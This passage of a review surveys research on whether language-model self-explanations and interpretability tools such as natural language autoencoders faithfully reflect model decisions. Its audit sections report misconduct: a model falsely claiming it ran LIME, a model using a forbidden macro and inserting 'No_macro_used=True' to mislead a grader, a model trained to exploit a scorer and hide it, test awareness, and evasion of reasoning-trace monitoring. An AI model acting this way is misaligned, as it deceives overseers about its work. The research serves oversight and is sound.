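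Asking for scores word by word instead of field by field made a bigger difference. When Teofili and colleagues averaged the word scores within each field, the correlation between the resulting ranking of fields and the ranking from the field scores was often close to zero. The counterfactuals also matched the scores poorly. At word level, on average no more than 5% of the words that a counterfactual changed were among those with the highest scores. Some mismatch is legitimate because an attribution and a counterfactual answer different questions, but that can't easily justify a mismatch this large.

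At field level, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made the explanations of ChatGPT-5 and Llama significantly more faithful than the bare description did. For Claude, only two of twelve comparisons between prompts were significant. No prompt made the models' explanations as faithful as those from methods that rerun the model on altered records. At field level, the models' own counterfactuals changed the decision in 63% to 81% of cases on average, compared with 82% to 100% for those methods.

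The researchers then asked each model, in 20 conversations, how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run the attribution method LIME, and gave the formulas. It had not run LIME, and it admitted in several replies that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different procedures for different records, including word similarity and alphabetical distance. Claude consistently replied that it had not run the full algorithm and had used a rule of thumb, scoring fields by whether the two records disagreed on them. Teofili and colleagues call this honest. Claude's account is more believable than the others, but it could be consistent and still wrong, because they did not check whether its scores came from that rule.

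### A guided request for a counterfactual

The request that looks most helpful may not produce the most faithful explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, and judging whether one statement followed from another. After a model answered, they asked it to edit the text as little as possible so that its answer would change. They then gave the model the edited text to check whether its answer changed.

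They made the request in three ways. The plain prompt stated the original answer and asked for the edit. The chat-history prompt made the same request within the conversation where the model had answered. The guided prompt first asked the model to list the words that had caused its answer, and then to edit only words from that list. Averaging the published results over the 20 combinations of model and task gives these figures:

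| Prompt | Edits that changed the model's answer | Similarity of edited text to original (1 = identical) | Share of edits on words that people had marked as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Chat history | 65% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Guided | 63% | 0.80 | 46% |

The guided edits were smaller and closer to what people consider relevant, so they look like better explanations. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that they are less faithful, and suggest that they reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision process. Their figures support this mainly when the guided edits are compared with those from the chat-history prompt. Compared with the plain prompt, guidance raised the share of successful edits in 11 combinations and lowered it in nine. The nine include both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. On film reviews, for example, the 72-billion-parameter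 Qwen model's success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

The edits may also have failed because they were too small. Under the guided prompt, the model can change only the words on its list, and a smaller edit is less likely to change the answer. A failed edit could therefore mean that the model listed the wrong words, or that it listed the right ones and changed too few of them. Either way, guidance made the explanations look better without reliably making them more faithful.

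Model size mattered far more than the prompt. Across the three prompts, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer on film reviews 4% of the time and the largest 89%. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Evidence about a small model's self-explanations is therefore a poor guide to a large model's, and vice versa.

### The semantic invariance test

In these experiments, changing the prompt could affect both the decision and the model's account of it. Szeider designed a test that changes only the wording around a task. A report that tracks how the task is going should stay the same under such changes, a property he calls semantic invariance.

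Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data until a validation system accepted it. The system rejected every submission with a new demand, and the models did not know that success was impossible. With every action, a model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). The ratings are outputs, and the test does not depend on whether the models feel anything.

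In half of the 80 main runs, the models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their internal processing. Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain or resistance". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, the models had a neutral tool that reported that the system was working normally. Another 120 runs separated the effect of the tool's description from that of its message, and tested an instruction to ignore the wording.

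The table gives the average change in the strain rating between using a tool and the model's next action.

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief description, plainer message | Relief tool, told to ignore the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | Too few uses to judge |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | Never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −2.41 |
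| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −1.12 |

Overall, reported strain fell by 1.17 points after a model used the relief tool, although none of the runs succeeded. The description alone produced an average fall of 1.29 points. When Szeider instead kept the soothing message and made the description plainer, GPT-5.1's ratings did not change, Claude's and Grok's fell less, and Gemini's fell about as much either way.

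The models chose when to use the tools, which weakens the comparison in the first two columns. Because the relief tool's description recommended it for strain, models may have been more likely to use it when their ratings were high, and high ratings tend to fall anyway. Szeider answers that the models also chose when to use the neutral tool, but that tool's description did not mention strain. His comparison of whole sessions is more convincing because it doesn't depend on when a model used the tool. Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 with the neutral tool and by 1.26 with the relief tool between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth. The other models showed the same pattern, though the difference was small for Gemini (0.75 against 0.62). The share of descriptions in words that were positive went from 34.5% before a reset to 39.4% after, which is not a statistically significant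 difference.

The abstract reports that an explicit instruction to ignore the wording does not suppress the effect, but the body of the paper claims this for only two of the four models. The instruction was to base ratings on task outcomes and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after the reset. Gemini's figure of −2.41 is weak evidence that the instruction backfired, because the statistical model weighted each run equally and one run with almost no effect supplied 17 of the 45 observations. The simple average was −1.71. Claude stopped using the tool, so there was nothing to measure, and GPT-5.1 used it only 16 times.

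Szeider offers two explanations for the result. The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief without changing in any other way. Or the description may have changed their internal processing and the ratings reported this accurately, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going.

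The test covers a language model's reports of its own states, so it doesn't show that a model would misreport why it recommended refusing a loan. It is more relevant to a system that reports its own confidence, such as one that passes a file to a human whenever it reports being unsure. Szeider suggests adding a meaningless message such as "calibration complete" and checking whether reported confidence rises, but he did not run that version.

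### Reasoning traces that leave out the hint

A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, which makes it look more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still omit other influences on the answer. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a bias to the prompt, such as the remark "I think the answer is (A)", and it changed the models' answers. The reasoning often did not mention the bias and gave other grounds for the answer the bias favoured.

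Those models reasoned step by step because the prompt asked them to. Newer reasoning models learn to do so through reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards successful outputs. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested such models with hints. It took the cases where a hint had influenced the answer and checked whether the trace acknowledged it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) review this research in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* and report that reasoning models appear more faithful than earlier ones but could still improve. Szeider also cites work that found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with no planted hint.

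Cheah and colleagues point out a weakness in tests that count only the cases where the hint affected the model's answer. A model that mentioned every hint, including those it had disregarded, would get a perfect score. An overseer reading its traces would see a long list of possible influences but could not tell which were real.

Developers' safety staff also read traces, often with software, to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In September 2026 OpenAI said that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions. Gizmodo quoted its safety card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models.

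### Training models to give faithful accounts

Training might make self-explanations reliable if prompts can't. But nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance, because they depend on what the particular model does. For example, a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's.

Doi and colleagues avoided this problem by generating approximate explanations from the model's own behaviour. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an openly available language model. For each text, they hid one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They used the word with the largest effect as the target explanation in training. If the model classified "I hate waking up early" as negative, for example, that word might be "hate". They then trained the models to explain themselves in one of three styles: naming the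 word, rewriting the text with the word blacked out, or replacing the word to reverse the answer.

Training raised the share of explanations that passed a faithfulness check in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. When the larger model judged the sentiment of tweets, for example, the share rose from 14% to 26% for naming the word and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Most of the named words still failed the check, partly because removing a single word often can't change an answer, however important the word is. Even in a sample of the training examples constructed for this model and task, only 30% of the named words passed.

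The gains carried over between styles, so a model that had learned only to name the important word also became better at blacking it out or replacing it. The gains carried over less well to new tasks. Training the larger model to name words in tweets raised its score by 7 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 4 points on sorting news articles, but models trained in the other two styles did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

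Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted either a stray word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, so it would gain nothing by mentioning every insertion.

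For inserted stray words, the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation mentioned rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The gain for inserted opinions is less certain, because the paper prints the same scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for two different tests, one of detecting an influence when asked about it and one of disclosing it in an explanation. Detection and disclosure turned out to be separate skills. Models that had learned through ordinary supervised training to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer still tended not to mention it in their explanations.

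The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to new datasets but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained on stray words, reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions. Training on opinions did not help with stray words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. This seriously limits the training's value for oversight, because auditors are often looking for an influence that nobody anticipated and that the model was therefore never trained to disclose.

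The gains may also be smaller than they appear. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from more honest explanations. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of naming a false influence but gives a reviewer less context.

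### Should usefulness replace faithfulness?

Herrewijnen and colleagues read the evidence differently, describing self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable, where "actionable" means that they can help people make better decisions. They doubt that current faithfulness tests suit language models. A common test removes the words an explanation names and checks whether the answer changes, but a language model may fill the gap from its general knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to assess whether self-explanations improve decisions. Mayne and colleagues gave this approach some support in 2026, when they found that such explanations help predict what a model will do.

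One proposed use of a language model is to turn an accurate but technical explanation, such as a table of attributions, into plain language, with a separate check that it hasn't added or dropped anything. Another is to present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. Several models could also argue for different views, so that a group of people considers more than one.

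Their position on faithfulness shifts somewhat. In the main argument they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and warn that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They go further in the conclusion and recommend moving beyond faithfulness and plausibility as the primary objectives.

Cheah and colleagues disagree, arguing that when explanations don't match decisions, they create "a fabricated paper trail" that complicates safety audits. A fabricated explanation can be clear, relevant and easy to act on, so being useful to the reader doesn't solve this problem.

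Which view is right depends on what the overseer uses the text for. A loan officer can treat "the debts are high for this income" as an argument and check it against the file. If the argument is sound, it is a good reason to refuse the loan whether or not it was the model's reason. An auditor who suspects that the model penalises certain postcodes can't rely on the sentence, because the model could have written it even if the postcode had decided the case. The applicant's right under the GDPR also concerns the model's actual reason, because a sound argument that the model did not use was not "actually applied" to her data.

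## Why several incompatible explanations can fit the same model

When a language model refuses a loan, the developer's safety staff can examine its computation instead of relying on the model's own account of why. For each piece of text, every layer of the model produces an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers that later layers use. Staff can record these activations, switch off parts of the model and rerun the case as often as they like. Even with all this evidence, an explanation can be non-identifiable, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

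### An explanation as a simpler model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general account of how this happens, treating an explanation as a simpler model that someone fits to a complicated one to answer a chosen set of questions. For example, "The model refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income" is a simpler model of this kind because anyone can use it to predict the decision on a new application.

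Whoever builds an explanation has to choose which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. One question might be "What would the model do if this applicant had no debts?", and the permitted form might be a rule with one threshold. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[ D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

where E is the average over the chosen questions q, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one permitted candidate has the lowest error. If several tie, the researchers argue that a method should report the whole set, not whichever member the software happened to find.

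They distinguish four ways for an explanation to fail. Estimation error comes from limited data or careless statistics, so an auditor who examines 50 applications may arrive at a different rule from one who examines another 50. Misspecification means that even the best permitted explanation fits poorly, as when a rule with one threshold has to describe a model in which debts matter only for applicants with low incomes. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth failure is a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. For example, an auditor might work out applicants' postcodes from a model's activations and then report that the model uses postcodes in its decisions. More data reduces estimation error but does not resolve non-identifiability, which the researchers consider the deepest of the four problems.

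### Explanations of random networks

The paper's title refers to an experiment from 2009. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional content. The analysis tested so many places that some passed by chance, and it did not correct for this.

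The equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to explain. *Dead Salmons* gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe, which is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from activations, also beat chance. The researchers deliberately left out the statistical correction, which they expect would remove the correlations.

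In a larger experiment, researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using the normal BERT and 100 randomised copies. The sentiment probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the normal BERT, which many people would take as evidence that BERT has learned to represent sentiment. But it did not do significantly better than the probes on the randomised copies at any layer, although the gap grew in later layers. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, those on the normal BERT beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

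A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors that the model looks up for each word, before any layer has processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore added something, but most of the location information recovered was already in the initial vectors.

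A random network can contain information about sentiment because it still gives each word its own vector. A probe can learn that the vector for "awful" tends to occur in bad reviews. The probe's accuracy correctly measures what someone can extract from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network worked out the sentiment.

Other researchers have found similar results with very different methods. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that heatmaps of the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier could still look plausible after they randomised the classifier's weights. Heap and colleagues found apparently meaningful components in random language models using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of recurring parts. Méloux and colleagues, and Sutter and colleagues, obtained explanations of random networks using methods that intervene on the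 computation. Comparing a network's results with those from randomised copies can expose many of these cases, but it can't be used to choose between two explanations of a trained network.

### Too little evidence, or too many causes

Several explanations can fit a model equally well for two main reasons. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to separate the candidates. In the earlier Shapley example, the outputs for real applicants can't show whether the formula uses the input or its exact copy. Attributions have a related weakness. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images in ways that left a classifier's output unchanged but changed the attribution map almost arbitrarily. The usual remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, such as only simple ones.

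The other source is overdetermination, where the model contains several mechanisms and each is enough to produce the output. Suppose that a lender's model has two internal components, A and B, and both switch on when an applicant has had a bankruptcy. The model refuses the loan if A or B is on. For an applicant with a bankruptcy, switching components off gives these results:

| Components left on | Decision |
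|---|---|
| A and B | Refuse |
| B only | Refuse |
| A only | Refuse |
| Neither | Approve |

In a removal test, an investigator switches off one component and checks whether the decision changes. Removing A changes nothing, and neither does removing B, so the investigator might conclude that neither matters. In a sufficiency test, the investigator keeps one component and switches off the rest. Either A or B alone produces the refusal, so each looks like the full explanation. These opposite conclusions come from the same two rows of the table, because removing A is the same experiment as keeping only B.

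The explanations "the model refuses because of A", "because of B" and "because of either" all predict every decision correctly. A preference for simplicity rules out the third, even though it is the correct one, and leaves the first two equally favored. Because A and B play identical roles, no neutral preference can separate them.

Asking more questions can rule out some of the competing explanations. If the investigator switches A on by hand for an applicant with no bankruptcy, the model refuses her. The explanation that mentions only B predicts an approval, so it is wrong. Switching on B instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A. *Dead Salmons* shows that adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer everything correctly. In a large network, it is hard to know which questions to add, because spare mechanisms may operate only in some contexts and nobody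 has a general way to find the interventions that separate them.

Real networks seem to have spare mechanisms. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that removing important components of a language model often left its behaviour unchanged because other components compensated, which they called the hydra effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Removing a feature that responded to one particular name lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7 points, compared with an average preference of 3.7 for the right answer. The model still got 98% of the sentences right with fifteen such features removed at once.

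Redundancy could explain this, but accuracy is a coarse measure that counts a narrow preference the same as a strong one. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so most of the relevant information may have been elsewhere in the model.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Probes and removal tests leave a person to interpret the numbers. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns an activation directly into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model they want to study. The process has four steps:

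1. The researchers record an activation h from one layer of the original model while it processes a text.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs its estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns from the correct activations. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activations more accurately.

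The rebuilding error can be low even if the text z is false or unreadable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the rebuilding improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from what it had learned in this first stage. The rebuilt activations accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the originals after the first stage and 60–80% after full training.

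### What auditors have found with them

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the autoencoder's text mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before the user mentioned vodka. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and later found such examples.

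In another test, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's text suggested that Claude had calculated the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces the components that contribute to an output, supported this. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The text described this line as a way to mislead a grader.

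The most important use for safety staff is detecting whether a model registers that it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only in tests could pass all of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of Claude's responses and flagged the response if the description at any position referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude itself never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it.

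The rate is useful for comparing evaluations but doesn't show how often a model suspects a test. On an evaluation about blackmail, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the method flagged it, partly because 50 positions are a small sample of a long response.

The researchers also had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model's training had included documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in the program that scores a model's answers, and had taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the result depended on which of the model's layers the natural language autoencoder read. The output of one that read a later layer mentioned some of the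 model's individual habits but not the scoring program behind them.

### How much of the text is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false claims about the input at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, when the input concerned Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that did not appear in the input. They therefore recommend trusting themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text. They also check claims against the original input and confirm important findings by another method.

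The first two rules have some experimental support, since thematic and recurring claims were true more often. But the experiments covered only claims about the input. Nobody knows whether the same rules work for claims about the model's processing, because those claims can't be checked against a transcript.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the source text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the source contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description from a Qwen autoencoder gave Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. The percentages may overstate how much is false, because "unsupported"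 covers anything the source doesn't state or imply, which could include a correct description of what the model was about to write.

The descriptions were still informative. Another judge, which saw a description but not the source, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as the autoencoders got better at reconstruction, unlike in Anthropic's account.

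They trace part of the problem to what the training rewards. The reconstructor must output a single activation, so its best output is an average of the possibilities. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" eliminates half the possibilities, but east and west average out to the centre, just as all four directions do. The training therefore doesn't reward the verbaliser for this true and useful description.

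Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trains it to remove the noise. Including "east or west" in the description now helps the reconstructor, so the verbaliser earns a reward for it. The table compares the two methods on three open models. The behaviour score measures how well a judge could predict from the description whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

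| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, original method | Same, Flow-NLA | Behaviour score, original method | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 75 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% | 82 | 85 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% | 74 | 70 |

This is a clear improvement, but well over half the claims still lack support. Flow-NLA also rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. Lek and colleagues mention that Zhang and Turner found that autoencoders with different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility. This finding connects the problem to non-identifiability, because it shows that a good rebuilding score doesn't single out one description.

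### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that better training of this kind can't solve the problem. They imagine a description claiming that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation, and the rebuilding score doesn't measure whether the second claim, about what the activation does, is true. A false account of the activation's purpose would score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to the same activation.

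Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested the explanation that the model was using the Texas component to find the capital, since the replacement might not have produced the predicted answer.

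In one intervention by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the autoencoder's description of the activation, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but not that it was a belief about rewards. It could equally have represented the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer.

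They make the same objection about awareness of being tested. Realistic prompts lower the measured rate, which shows that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but it could be a response to artificial wording or benchmark format.

They propose reporting the two kinds of claim separately and labeling any claim about an activation's purpose as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. The proposal is close to Anthropic's existing practice, since its researchers already treat the descriptions as hypotheses. The disagreement matters most for hidden goals and deception, where auditors most need the method and are least likely to have an independent way to check it.

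### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can write something true that it did not get from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier verbalisation methods, LIT and Patchscopes, on models with 8 billion parameters. On a common benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%, using Llama 3.1. The same model also got 64% without any activations, when given only the input text and the question. A good score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the input.

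Li and colleagues then trained a model on biographies of invented people, with invented countries, foods and sports. The verbaliser was not trained on these biographies, and both methods scored zero on every question about them. In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser was trained on the biographies, but the model it was describing was not. The verbaliser's answers still matched the biographies 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but even those drew on the verbaliser's own knowledge.

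These experiments did not include natural language autoencoders, whose verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study and so has the same knowledge. This removes the mismatch but makes it harder to tell where a claim came from. In the audit of the model with the hidden objective, the autoencoder's explanations sometimes mentioned the fictional Oxford study by name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not included the study in the autoencoder's training data, but they note that the autoencoder's starting weights carried implicit knowledge of it. The name could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights.

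### The pragmatic reply

One response is that an explanation only has to answer the questions it was built for. *Dead Salmons* argues that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but that the model determines which explanations do best once someone has chosen the questions, the permitted forms of explanation and the measure of error.

In the bankruptcy example, a case reviewer who only wants to predict refusals can use any of the three explanations, whether it mentions A, B or both. The choice matters to an engineer who wants to stop the refusals. If she relies on the explanation that mentions only A and deletes that component, the model will go on refusing the same people.

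Some interpretability researchers are realists, who want to find the one algorithm they believe a network implements. The pragmatic view doesn't refute this belief, but realists still need evidence that rules out the alternatives. Under the pragmatic view, researchers can choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. The framework requires them to disclose their choice of questions but doesn't prevent a biased one. Usefulness can also mislead, since a method may score well on a practical task for the same reason that a probe succeeds on a random network.

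For the agent that investigated the hidden objective, it may not matter whether the name of the Oxford study came from the activation or from the verbaliser's memory. Both came from the model under investigation, and either gave the agent a lead. A safety team that wants to know why the model gave a particular answer needs to know which source it was, because a fact the model learned in training may have played no part in that answer.

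## How people read and misread explanations

A faithful explanation can still mislead, because readers have to interpret it. A bar chart of each input's contribution to a decision usually omits the baseline used to measure the contributions and what would happen if an input changed, so readers make their own assumptions about both.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls an explanation leaky when it hides details for simplicity but readers need those details to know which conclusions are safe. The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed fixed. They generally understood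 what an explanation showed directly. When a question went beyond that, they rarely concluded that the explanation couldn't answer it, and instead worked out an answer from their own assumptions.

### Four misreadings

Readers often take an input's importance as advice on what to change. One participant saw three negative contributions and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". In the loan example, income and debts both counted against the applicant when the lender compared her with its city branch, but raising her debts would have made things worse. Four of the nine participants made this inference from the attribution. Seven made the reverse mistake with the counterfactual, assuming that the inputs it changed had mattered most to the original score.

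People can also mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues altered census data so that an unusual number of people with high incomes appeared to be 38 years old. A model trained on the data predicted higher incomes at 38, and a chart explaining the model showed this accurately. One data scientist was "not sure why" incomes would be higher at that age, but decided that the explanation "clearly shows it".

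People also assume that the model did not use inputs missing from the explanation. A participant in the same study looked at a chart of the most important inputs, found them reasonable, and concluded that ethnicity and gender bias had little effect on the model. But an input can rank low or drop off a short list because the data splits it across several columns, like the five separate debts in the loan example. The census data recorded education twice, as a category and as a number, and only three of 11 data scientists noticed a problem there.

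Finally, readers take a highlighted region to be the reason for the output. Suppose a model flags a chest scan as suspicious, the software highlights the top of one lung, and the doctor sees a faint shadow there. She will probably conclude that the model responded to the shadow. But the highlight only shows which part of the image the model was sensitive to, and that part may also contain a rib or a pacemaker wire.

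### Seeing intentions in a highlight

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) traces the mistake about highlights to how people explain each other's behaviour. People look for causes, but they also attribute beliefs and goals, which psychologists call social attribution. In 1944, Heider and Simmel found that people even described animated shapes as having emotions and intentions. Similarly, someone who notices that translation software always makes doctors male may think the software believes that all doctors are men.

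According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a reader who sees highlighted words in a text imagines that a person marked them, likely for one of two reasons. One is to summarise the text before making a decision. A summary should include everything that informed the decision and should be chosen without an answer in mind. The other is to give evidence for a decision already made. Evidence should support the decision and be enough to justify it, but it can leave things out.

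Many systems that produce highlights fit neither reading. In these systems, a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone, which is why researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a system classifying this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed". The selector may have picked that word only because "Iran" was strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data, even though the highlight makes the error look like an innocent mistake. If its training rewarded highlights like those that people choose, the selector would learn to pass on "disappointed" and leave out "Iran", which people would be reluctant to give as a reason.

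The pattern of highlighting can also carry information that readers don't notice. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the outputs of three existing systems from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a news classification task, they succeeded 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nothing in the method prevents the predictors from using the positions, though these results don't prove that they did.

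To make a highlight fit the summary reading, the selector would have to work without any knowledge of the task, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that did. For the evidence reading, they propose changing the order of the steps:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The selector picks words that support this output.
3. A check confirms that the predictor gives the same output from those words alone.

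The selector can no longer determine the output, because the predictor has already produced it. But the highlight may still miss the cause. If "disappointed" alone is enough for a negative label, it passes the check, even if "Iran" decided the label in the full review. In that case, a reader can correctly take "disappointed" as evidence for the label but would be wrong to take it as the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight is not a complete account and that many highlights can pass the check. They suggest choosing between them by highlighting the words that favour the model's output over a particular alternative, called a foil.

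### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur and colleagues studied whether technical knowledge prevents these mistakes. They gave 11 people who build models at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and one of two explanation tools. One tool was SHAP. The other displayed a generalized additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up one curve for each input. Everyone also received a printed tutorial on the mathematics and the charts.

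The exercise contained six common problems, including the false cluster of 38-year-olds. Participants found only 2.5 on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and machine learning practitioners. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The altered charts didn't significantly change how reasonable people found the explanations, but they did lower people's confidence in the model. These participants seem to have noticed something odd and blamed the model rather than the chart. An overseer who makes the same mistake could reject a sound model because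 of a bad explanation.

Few participants voiced suspicion, and about two thirds of the sample rated the model as closer to ready for use than unready. One person who saw the rearranged charts made up a story about education, marriage and work to justify the results. More experienced data scientists were less likely to do this. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. The study is six years old and covers only two tools, so its numbers may not hold for current software.

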